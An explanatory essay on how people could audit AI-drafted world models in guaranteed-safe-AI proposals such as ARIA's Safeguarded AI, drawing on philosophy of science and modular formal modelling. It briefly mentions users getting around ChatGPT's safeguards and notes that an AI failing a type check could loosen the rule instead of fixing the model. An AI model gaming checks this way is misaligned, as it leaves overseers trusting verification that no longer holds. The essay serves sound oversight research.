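# Auditing AI-Built World Models Through Modular, Human-Readable Formal Languages

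## Why people have to audit the world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which people would use an AI system only if it came with a quantitative safety guarantee, comparable to what regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear power plants. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and included several earlier research plans in it. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee, because testers can miss dangerous behaviour even when they look for it. They note that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

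The proposals therefore supplement testing with a proof about how the AI system will behave in a mathematical model of its surroundings. For a power grid or an epidemic, such a model may be too large for people to write by hand, so AI systems would draft much of it. People would then have to decide whether to rely on those drafts. One way to make that feasible is to write the model in a formal language, in modules that specialists can read one at a time.

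### What a proof about an AI system proves

A guarantee of this kind has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, including how it responds to the AI system's actions. The safety specification states formally, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier works out how far the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, it produces a proof certificate, which a simple program can check.

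Suppose an AI controller sets the output of each power station on a grid every five minutes. The world model would describe how fast each station can raise its output, how demand varies with the hour and the weather, and what happens to the grid when supply falls short. The specification might be that the chance of a blackout on any given day stays below one in a million. The verifier looks for a proof that, according to the model, the controller meets the specification.

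Suppose the model assumes that demand never rises by more than 500 megawatts in five minutes, and the proof uses this assumption. One evening demand jumps by 900 megawatts in five minutes and causes a blackout. Every step of the proof is still correct, because the certificate showed only that blackouts are rarer than the limit if the grid behaves as modelled. Rechecking the proof cannot reveal that the assumption is false, since the checker has access only to the proof and the model, not to the grid.

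Dropping the world model would not help much, because a verifier could then only establish relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. It could prove, for instance, that the controller never orders a station above its rated capacity. To prove that the controller's orders won't cause a blackout, it would need some account of how those orders affect the grid.

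Certificates are attractive because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. People don't need to understand the AI system or even the proof, so an untrusted AI system can search for the proof. But the guarantee then depends almost entirely on the specification and the world model, both of which are longer than the checker.

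A calculation in the same paper illustrates how much a proof's assurance depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence that the real system will meet its specification. The grid controller takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in ten thousand, the bound is about 97 per cent for one day but less than one in 30,000 for a year of 105,120 steps. The system may still meet its specification over the year, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it. The value of ε has to come from data or from people who know grids, and critics such as a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubt that useful bounds of this kind are feasible.

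### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and in the way the developers built the system.
- Level 1: the world model is a black-box simulator that developers have trained on data.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and how likely the effects are. People test the system by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have already made, such as those in the scientific literature.
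- Level 3: the world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps generated with the help of machine learning, and human domain experts have fully audited them.
- Level 4: someone has formally proved that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics. Roughly, the simplified model allows for everything that the laws allow.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world.

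One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the society around it. Level 4 would remove much of the need for expert opinion, but according to the paper, producing and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computation. For epidemics, economies and ecosystems, level 3 is probably the best achievable in the near term.

Level 3 is also the first level whose definition requires people to have examined the model's contents. At level 2, they test how the generating system treats models they already know. According to the paper, probabilistic programs written by language models could reach level 2, level 3 or possibly level 4, depending on how far people audit them. An audit can therefore move a program from level 2 to level 3 without changing its text, so any extra safety at level 3 comes from the audit.

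The phrase "fully audited" leaves open how many experts must audit the world model, which fields they must come from, and whether any of them must understand the entire model. These questions matter because no single expert could vouch for the models that some of the paper's applications need. A medical diagnosis agent would need a model of human physiology, pathology and the environmental causes of disease, and an agent for stabilising the climate would need a model of climate dynamics under various interventions. The paper's separate scale for safety specifications comes closer to an answer. At its level 5, AI systems have assembled the specifications from parts and people have audited every part, but the definition does not mention auditing how the parts are put together.

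Human behaviour is a further difficulty for the auditor. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and interpretable. They propose using nondeterministic models, which list possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. A probabilistic model of a driver at a junction might give a 95 per cent chance of braking and a 5 per cent chance of driving on. A nondeterministic model would list only the two behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds whichever one occurs. The listed behaviours may themselves involve chance. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, where nobody can justify the odds, Knightian.

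This makes the auditor's job easier in one respect. An expert no longer has to judge whether 95 per cent is right, only whether the list omits something the driver might do, such as reversing, which is easy to forget. But a long list can make the proof impossible or force the AI system into extreme caution, so whoever writes the model has a reason to keep the list short.

### The root of trust

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the clearest statement that checking the world model requires people to be able to read it. It is the first thesis of a funding programme, also called Safeguarded AI, that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, launched to put these ideas into practice. The thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous AI agent act only within limits that people had agreed.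 The gatekeeper's proofs would rely on the world model as the definitive account of what might happen where the agent operates.

Dalrymple calls such a model a "root of trust", a computer security term for the component on which every other assurance depends. He argues that if the models are to serve as a root of trust, teams of humans must audit them, so the modelling language has to be understandable to humans. The language must also suit formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of systems, because machines have to construct and check proofs about the models.

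If another AI system audited the model, somebody would have to audit that system, which is a clear reason to require human auditors. This requirement is stricter than the position in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which holds that a world model should "ideally" be interpretable. Dalrymple is the first-named author of both sources, so their agreement is not independent support. The argument for a human-readable language is weaker. Such a language is necessary for a human audit but far from sufficient, because a person may understand each line of a model and still be unable to judge a hundred thousand of them.

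The thesis identifies the readers as domain experts who are not mathematicians. Dalrymple wanted a tool they could use to develop and refine models of the systems they know, with AI "copilots" helping to write them. The modelling language would be general enough to combine many existing ways of modelling. He also wanted models from different fields to work together, for example to show how a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. An epidemiologist would understand one half of that model and a grid engineer the other.

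### What ARIA changed in 2025 and 2026

The original programme had three areas: the modelling language and its tools, machine learning, and applications. The machine-learning area included training AI systems to help scientists write world models, for example by extracting them from scientific papers. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the competition for that area's main award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of these capabilities to arrive by default. Paying a team to develop them therefore seemed much less valuable to him than it had at the start. Even before the cancellation, he had thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody.

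ARIA then changed the programme's applications area, dropping a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems (in which software controls physical processes, such as those on a power grid) and turning to cybersecurity. The agency explained on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI had advanced faster than projected, falsifying the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director.

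In *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis, which ARIA released in May 2026, Ammann moved the £18m once meant for machine learning into tools. She judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before and made societal resilience the new aim, but her argument on auditing is, if anything, sharper than Dalrymple's. She writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people have to accept without proof for the guarantee to mean anything. Machines can check everything else, so people have to concentrate on examining the trust base. World models are among its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues had defended them on the ground that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

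Ammann hopes that new interfaces will help auditors by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, until a small human team can reliably audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. The thesis does not test this. She also keeps scientific modelling, including climate and epidemiology, as a possible application, but says the target of verification there may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistency check can expose contradictions between modules but not errors the modules share, so experts alone would have to judge whether the models are true.

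The turn to cybersecurity makes auditing easier than it is for such models, because people can test software's assumptions by attacking it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for proposals from the same month, acknowledges that a proof removes bugs only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete, and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA's remedy is to pay an independent team to attack the verified software for one week in every eight. An attacker can find a bad assumption about a firewall within days, but nobody can test a model of the climate this way.

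Since then ARIA has moved the programme to its *Trust Everything, Everywhere* research area and opened the cybersecurity funding to applications on a rolling basis. Its latest programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the machine-learning area as cancelled. But the page also lists 22 theory projects, some of them finished, that include work on world models, and ARIA still describes certificates as arguments about a controller combined with a world model. Work on AI systems that write world models also continues elsewhere. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that the new thesis has "stepped back" from this work but that his company, HASH, is still investing in it. HASH has a stake in this work because it leads the programme's research on how people and AI systems work together and sells modelling software.

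### From audited parts to an audited whole

If nobody can audit the whole of a large world model, the natural response is to divide it. A module is a part with its own states and rules, which people can read and change separately. An interface consists of the variables through which one module affects others, together with whatever the authors have stated about their meaning, units and range. The case for human control of a modular model then depends on an inference:

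1. Domain experts can judge each module.
2. The interfaces state everything that matters between modules.
3. Sound modules and sound interfaces make a sound whole.

Therefore people have judged the whole.

Dalrymple's lockdown example shows the appeal of this approach and where it might fail. An epidemiologist audits a module that predicts the share of the population staying at home, and a grid engineer audits a module that uses this share to predict demand for electricity. Neither has to learn the other's subject. But the epidemiologist may be unable to tell a good AI-written module from one that is merely plausible, which would defeat the first premise. The lockdown may also keep repair crews away from the power lines. The interface has no variable for that effect, so the second premise would be false. The third premise may fail because two modules that are each accurate over the range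 experts tested can give each other inputs outside that range once connected.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises would show that the whole model is sound, but the conclusion is that people have judged it. Auditing a model means deciding whether it is fit to rely on for a stated purpose, and here the purpose is one for the whole model. An epidemiologist who approved the first module for predicting infections has not considered whether an error of five percentage points in the share of people at home could cause a blackout. The engineer could say how much such an error matters, but not how likely it is.

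The rival claim is that dividing the model only shifts the judgement to less visible decisions about where to draw the boundaries between modules, which variables should cross them and which effects to leave out. If an AI system drafted the model, it may have made those decisions itself. Each expert can honestly sign off on one part while nobody signs off on those decisions. If the inference holds, an investigator should be able to trace a blackout to a module or interface that a competent person wrongly approved, whereas if the rival claim is right, the cause will sometimes be a choice that no expert was ever asked to review.

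## How scientists come to trust theories that none of them can check alone

A large experiment or a broad theory draws on more specialities than anyone can master, so no scientist could check it alone. Scientists still accept some results and reject others through community judgement, the collective process of criticising, weighing and accepting theories, which includes trusting one another's competence. Philosophers who have studied this process describe several activities besides specialists approving the parts in their own fields. A modular audit of a world model would reproduce the specialists' approval but could easily leave out the other activities.

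### Relying on other people's evidence

Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that a drug does not work. A patient lacks this evidence but has good reason to think that the researcher has done the necessary studies. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that the patient's belief that the drug does not work is then rational, even if the patient could never follow the studies. But the patient's reasons concern whether the researcher knows what she is talking about, and they add nothing to the evidence against the drug. A chain of people who trust one another must therefore end with somebody who has that evidence.

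Scientists have to trust others about much of their own field, as a patient trusts a doctor. Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which rested on 47 sightings of short-lived "charmed" particles. One of the authors, William Bugg, told him that making the equipment had taken about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five groups to analyze the data, and one group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

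Hardwig reduced this kind of work to a schema. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*. C relies on A for *m* and knows that *m* implies *o*. D relies on B for *n* and on C for *o*, and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. Nobody has all the evidence for *p*. Either D knows *p* vicariously, without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows *p*. Hardwig let readers choose whichever conclusion they found easier to accept.

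D's own contribution, knowing that *n* and *o* together imply *p*, matters most for a modular world model. A and B can each be right without knowing this, but the community cannot reach *p* unless somebody does. In the lockdown example, somebody has to know that the epidemiologist's and the grid engineer's findings are together enough to determine whether the risk of a blackout is acceptable.

D also inherits value judgments along with the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) summarises Torsten Wilholt's argument that researchers constantly trade false alarms against missed effects by judging which mistake would be worse. An epidemiologist who worries more about missing an outbreak will choose different methods from one who worries more about an unnecessary lockdown. An engineer who uses the results takes on that preference,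 perhaps without knowing it.

Replication protects against error less than popular accounts of science suggest. According to Hardwig, scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems fishy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John Ioannidis and his collaborators, who found that researchers rarely attempt replications and that results often stay in the literature after others have contradicted them.

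An outsider who doubts an expert can ask other experts, but then he has to trust them too. His other option is to question the expert's motives. Hardwig observes that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test the argument itself. Much therefore depends on whether anyone who relies on a specialist's work knows the subject well enough to be a peer.

### Neighbours who can judge each other's work

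Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared science to a team assembling an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide the pieces equally and work alone, few of the pieces each one holds will fit together. They do far better when they work in sight of one another, because each piece one helper places creates openings for the others. Giving each expert a module to audit in isolation resembles having the helpers work alone.

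He then asked how specialists could form a joint opinion when none of them understands more than a tiny fraction of science. He answered that each scientist can usually judge an area somewhat wider than his own speciality, including parts of other people's. These areas overlap, so chains of neighbours run from astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is "split into thousands of fragments", and each scientist endorses most of it at second hand, through neighbours whom he can check for himself. Scientists exercise authority over one another, with nobody above them all.

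The trust Hardwig describes is less blind when scientists' expertise overlaps. D cannot check everything that C did, but someone in a neighbouring field, possibly D, can check much of it. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer whose modules share one variable have hardly any expertise in common. Someone who studies household electricity use could judge part of both modules, and might ask whether people who stay at home all do so at the same hours.

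Polanyi inferred from the overlaps that uniform standards would prevail across science, but he offered no measurements. Agreement between neighbours does not guarantee agreement across a long chain, because small differences at each link can add up. Reviewers within a single field also disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Lee, Sugimoto, Zhang and Cronin's review of research on peer review found poor consistency between reviewers and bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige.

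### Why shared criteria do not make a rule

Neighbours need something to judge each other's work by. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five characteristics of a good scientific theory, which he also called values:

- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor accepted theories about related matters.
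- Scope: it explains far more than the observations that prompted it.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads researchers to new findings.

Two scientists can hold all five values and still prefer different theories. Astronomers once had to choose between Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, with the sun there. Accuracy did not help them, because the new system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only in that his system explained the broad pattern of a planet's motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two. Calculating a planet's position took about the same amount of work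 in both systems.

Even when scientists compare two theories on accuracy alone, each theory may be more accurate about different things. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the older phlogiston theory had barely addressed. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could disagree about this without breaking any rule of science.

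Some philosophers had hoped for a general rule for choosing between theories. Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* gives the example of Rudolf Carnap, whose logic of induction was meant to establish how credible the evidence makes a hypothesis, though it did not extend to complex theories. Kuhn thought the search for such a rule was misguided. Samir Okasha later raised the possibility that no acceptable rule exists, by treating the criteria for a good theory like voters who rank the theories. Suppose that accuracy ranks three theories in the order X, Y, Z, simplicity in the order Y, Z, X and scope in the order Z, X, Y. Two of the three criteria then put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so a majority vote gives no consistent ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, shows that a similar problem affects every rule for combining rankings that meets a few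 mild conditions, such as that no single criterion always decides. According to *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, the lack of an acceptable rule would threaten the rationality of science, but the threat is smaller if we take seriously the subjective elements that Kuhn described.

An auditor of a world model has to do the same kind of weighing. One model of a grid may be more accurate on ordinary days and another in storms. The auditor can't choose between them just by filling in a form with a box for each of the five values, because the choice depends on what people want to use the model for.

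In his notes for a University of Pittsburgh seminar, *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), John Norton raises a more basic objection, which is that Kuhn never explains why theories that score well on his values should be true. A cult could also have a stable set of values, argue over how to apply them and give reasons for its doctrines. Norton thinks the connection to truth is easy to explain for consistency and accuracy and hardest for simplicity. His objection doesn't undermine Kuhn's point about rules, but it means that a record of careful deliberation is weak evidence for a model unless the deliberation was about whether the model fits the world.

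### Conditions for criticism

A community's treatment of its critics also helps to distinguish it from a cult. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino set four conditions for effective criticism. The community needs publicly recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its beliefs have to change over time in response to criticism. Critics and defenders have to share some standards, so that critics have something to appeal to. The last condition is a tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means that people may carry more weight because they are more competent, but not because they are more powerful. On this view, scientific claims count as objective to the extent that they have survived criticism from many points of view.

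An audit could most easily neglect the condition of uptake. A tool that records dissent gives critics a venue, but their objections change nothing if nobody has to answer them. Equality is also difficult for scientific communities. In a dissertation on Kuhn and his successors, Stephanie Solomon argues that professional hierarchies and shared social assumptions limit where criticism occurs and what form it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the case of Barbara McClintock, who correctly proposed that genes can change position. The historian Evelyn Keller argued that biologists' shared values made the proposal seem implausible from the outset.

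### Doubting a result before anyone finds the fault

Critics do not always need to find a mistake before they reject a conclusion. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms releasing up to a hundred electron volts of energy when they struck a metal wire. Polanyi thought that such a result, if true, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi later offered a possible explanation for it and concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring the experiments.

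A more recent and better documented case comes from OPERA, a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in central Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, from a beam that started about 730 kilometres away at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced, in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of some 18 metres. The team put the uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was unlikely to explain the early arrival. The result conflicted with special relativity, which holds that nothing with mass can reach the speed of light.

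Specialists had checked the main parts of the measurement. Surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres. The Swiss and German national metrology institutes had calibrated the link between the clocks at the two sites. The physicists had compared the timing of the proton pulses that produced the neutrinos with the arrival times of about 16,000 neutrinos. Even so, some members of the collaboration declined to sign the announcement.

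Many physicists outside OPERA also doubted that its neutrinos had outrun light, for reasons unrelated to its clocks. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Those neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so it was still possible that only more energetic neutrinos outrun light. But within days of the announcement, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos as fast and energetic as OPERA's would have lost much of their energy on the way by creating electron-positron pairs. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, received the same beam and saw no such loss.

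Neither argument identified a faulty part. Some critics thought the long proton pulses had skewed the statistical analysis, so CERN sent much shorter pulses in the autumn of 2011. Again, 20 neutrinos arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, which made the result look stronger.

The OPERA collaboration reported the main fault in February 2012. An optical fibre carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the detector's master clock underground. A loose connector on the fibre delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and stamped each neutrino with too early a time. A second fault, an oscillator that ran slightly fast, had hidden about 15 nanoseconds of the error. ICARUS published its own timing in March and found no difference between the neutrinos' speed and the speed of light. OPERA's corrected result agreed.

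Outsiders could doubt the conclusion without finding the loose connector, which hardly any of them could have done. They judged the result as a whole against knowledge that had not been used to produce it. Experts who each audited one module would have had good reason to approve the survey, the calibration and the statistics, because the main fault was in a connection.

Judgement of this kind can also go wrong. The physicists who doubted OPERA's result appealed to consistency, the same value that had counted against Copernicus. This gave them strong reason to suspect a fault but did not prove one existed. Repairing the cable and taking new measurements settled the matter. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh were right, but they took a bigger risk than OPERA's critics, who tested what would follow if the result were true.

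### The dispute over proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, even though a proof is either valid or not. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result in their own work. The paper describes two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, whose results contradicted each other. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. A third group then produced another proof that supported the American result, and opinion turned against the Japanese one, although no one had found an error in its proof.

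They thought formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, would get no such attention because the proofs would be too long and dull for anyone to read. They also thought that a computer's output declaring a program correct would deserve little belief. They added that requirements for a program start out informal, so translating them into a formal specification must be an informal step too.

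Advocates of verification have a good reply to the first argument. A small program can check a proof that nobody reads, as with the certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. In mathematics, such checking has even helped where the social process was not enough. After years of work, the referees of Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to pack spheres reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it but could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales and a large team completed a formal proof in 2014, which computers checked.

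In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer doubted verification for a different reason. A proof can establish something about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process and may not behave as the mathematics describes. World models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they describe a grid or an epidemic instead of a computer.

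Later systems supported part of each position. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof that an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C code meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, far more than most people would ever read, and producing it exposed 144 defects in code where testing had found 16. The team still had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported bugs in every compiler tested with random programs. In CompCert, a compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof, the bugs were in parts that the proof did not cover.

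*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that each run across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the developers had made false assumptions about the unverified code.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore wrong that an unread proof deserves no belief, but right about the informal step, which people still have to do. If AI systems write a very long world model, it may become the kind of text that the three expected nobody to read.

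### Five functions of community judgement

Scientific communities often do all this badly, an obvious objection to treating them as a standard for audits. Besides the failings of peer review and replication, there is outright misconduct. The *Lancet* took twelve years to retract the 1998 paper in which Andrew Wakefield linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Responsibility can also be spread so widely that no one can tell who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla about large collaborations whose members cannot follow one another's methods. They argue that differences in local standards may cancel out well enough for the result to be reliable, but that this does not settle who can vouch for its integrity. OPERA did have such people in its spokesperson and physics coordinator, who both resigned in March 2012 after a vote of no confidence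 failed to pass.

These failings are good reason not to treat a community's approval as proof, or to assume that an audit is safe because it resembles peer review. They are weaker as an argument for doing without the community, because isolated specialists would have the same biases and fewer people to correct them. An audit of a world model should therefore provide for five functions, even if scientists perform them unevenly:

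- Weighing values: people decide how much accuracy, simplicity and the other criteria count for the purpose at hand.
- Overlapping competence: wherever two parts meet, somebody can judge a good deal of both.
- Judging the whole from outside: people compare the conclusion with knowledge that did not go into it, whether or not they can find a faulty part.
- Open dissent: critics have somewhere to object, and good objections change what the community accepts.
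- Answerability: a named person or group answers for the whole result, including the connections between its parts.

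## How a world model is written as formal modules

How well an audit serves these functions depends partly on what the auditors have to read. A modular world model consists of small mathematical systems and a description of how they connect. ARIA's example of a lockdown that affects both an epidemic and a power grid is simple enough to build from scratch. The version below uses invented numbers and modules much cruder than any an epidemiologist or grid engineer would use.

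### What a module contains

Mathematicians call a module of this kind an open dynamical system. Myers (2020), in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, defines it as a system whose behaviour may depend on values from outside and which exposes some of its own variables. It has four parts:

- The state space is the set of conditions that the module can be in. For the epidemic, a state consists of two numbers: *s*, the share of people who can still catch the disease, and *i*, the share who currently have it.
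- The inputs are values that come from outside. The epidemic module has one input, *a*, which stands for the level of activity in society. It is 1 normally and 0.5 in lockdown.
- The update rule gives the next state, based on the current state and the inputs. In the epidemic module, the transmission rate is 0.3*a* per day and the recovery rate is 0.1. Each day, a share 0.3*a* × *s* × *i* of the population catches the disease, and a tenth of those who have it recover.
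- The outputs are the values that other modules can use. The epidemic module exposes *i* but not *s*.

Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, so *s* is close to 1 and *i* grows at a rate of 0.3*a* − 0.1 per day. This rate is 0.20 normally and 0.05 in lockdown. After ten days, 100 cases would become about 620 without a lockdown and 163 with one.

The grid module has the same input. Its state, which is also its output, is electricity demand in gigawatts. Its update rule sets the next day's demand to 16 + 24*a*, where the 16 gigawatts cover uses that continue whatever happens, such as hospitals. A lockdown cuts demand from 40 gigawatts to 28.

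Experts can write an update rule as a formula or draw it as a diagram, such as a Petri net, in which circles hold quantities and boxes turn some quantities into others. In a Petri net of the epidemic, an "infect" box takes one susceptible person and one infected person and returns two infected people. A "recover" box takes one infected person and returns one recovered person.

Topos Institute's *Symbolic presentations of dynamical systems* (2023) shows how such a drawing determines a module that runs in continuous time. The amounts in the circles are the state, and the rates of the boxes are the inputs. Each box runs at a speed proportional to its rate and to the amounts it uses. Rates of 0.3*a* and 0.1 give the continuous version of the epidemic module's rule.

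### Wiring modules together

The model needs a third module, for government policy, to set *a*. Its state is either "normal" or "lockdown", its input is the share of people infected, and its output is *a*. Its update rule imposes a lockdown on the day after the infected share exceeds 1 per cent and lifts it on the day after the share falls back to that level.

To wire the model, its author connects the epidemic module's output to the policy module's input. The author then connects the policy module's output to the input of both the epidemic module and the grid module. If 0.9 per cent of people have the disease on day 0 and nearly everyone else can catch it, the model runs as follows:

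| Day | Infected | *a* | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90% | 1 | 40 GW |
| 1 | 1.08% | 1 | 40 GW |
| 2 | 1.30% | 0.5 | 40 GW |
| 3 | 1.36% | 0.5 | 28 GW |

The three modules form one larger module. Its state combines the states of all three, and its update rule applies their rules at the same time, taking each wired input from the output it is connected to. Any input the author leaves unwired becomes an input of the larger module. Other people can use the larger module as a component without looking inside it.

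The larger module also behaves in ways that nobody wrote into any of its parts. Infections still grow during the lockdown, by 5 per cent a day at first, so the share of people infected stays above the threshold. That share starts to fall only once about a third of the population has caught the disease, and the lockdown continues after that. Working out what checks on the parts can guarantee about the whole is harder than connecting the parts.

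Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, treat the wiring as a mathematical object separate from the modules. An author could therefore replace the epidemic module with a better one and keep the wiring, if the new module had the same inputs and outputs. Separate wiring also gives auditors a definite list of connections to examine, though the list contains only the effects that somebody chose to include.

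Modules can also share variables. In CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, the author declares that a variable in one module is the same as a variable in another, without saying which module sets it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives an example using a small model in which more prey lead to more predators and more predators lead to fewer prey. The author uses the model twice, first for rabbits eating grass and then for foxes eating rabbits, and declares that the predator in the first copy is the prey in the second. For the lockdown, the author would declare that the epidemic and grid modules have the same *a*, although this does not establish that the epidemiologist and the engineer mean the same thing by activity.

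### What a type checker can verify

A type specifies what kind of value belongs in a given place, such as a share between 0 and 1 or a power in gigawatts. A type checker is a program that finds where the types in a model do not match. In the lockdown model, it could verify that every input has exactly one source and that each wire carries the right kind of value. If the language distinguishes gigawatts from shares, the checker would reject a model in which electricity demand is wired to the epidemic module's activity input.

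But if somebody swapped the digits of 24 by mistake, the checker would still accept 16 + 42*a* as the rule for the grid. Normal demand would then be 58 gigawatts instead of 40, which is wrong but has the right units. Only someone who knows grids, or has data from one, could spot the error.

Type checkers can enforce richer rules than this. In *Changing the frame*, Evan Patterson (2026), one of CatColab's developers, demonstrates some of these rules on a sample of US airline itineraries. The sample has three tables, for tickets, the directions of travel on each ticket, and individual flights. Patterson first has a language model describe how the tables link to one another, and the checker tests every link in the data. He then adds a rule that a flight must belong to the same ticket as the direction of travel that contains it. Language models also proposed other rules, many but not all of which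 held for the data.

Patterson calls the checker "perfectly reliable" at testing links, which is reasonable because the test only compares the data with the rules. A row that names the wrong airport may still obey every rule. His demonstration also has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many mistakes people would have made without the tool.

Patterson thinks strict rules matter more now that language models write so much code. An experienced programmer notices when a change departs from the assumptions behind a program and may reconsider the design, whereas a language model tends to take the easiest route to a result. But strict rules are frustrating when they forbid something an author needs. He suspects this is why people prefer spreadsheets and general programming languages, where they can usually find some way to continue. He proposes keeping the rules strict but making them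 easy to change.

If an AI system writes a model that fails a check, it could satisfy the checker by either repairing the model or loosening the rule. Auditors therefore need to review changes to the rules as carefully as changes to the modules.

### Why ARIA wanted a framework instead of a fixed vocabulary

In computer science, an ontology is a list of the kinds of thing that exist and how they may relate. An ontology for the lockdown example might include people, hospitals, power stations and households. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked for a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can define many ontologies, and rejected a modelling language with a single fixed one. Ordinary differential equations are an example of a meta-ontology, because they describe quantities and their rates of change without specifying what the quantities are.

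Dalrymple took his reason from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that the world is endlessly complex, so developers should build in methods for finding that complexity instead of their own simple ideas about it. Dalrymple, for example, wanted the language to describe how vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic, but a list drawn up for people, hospitals and power stations would have no entry for a research project.

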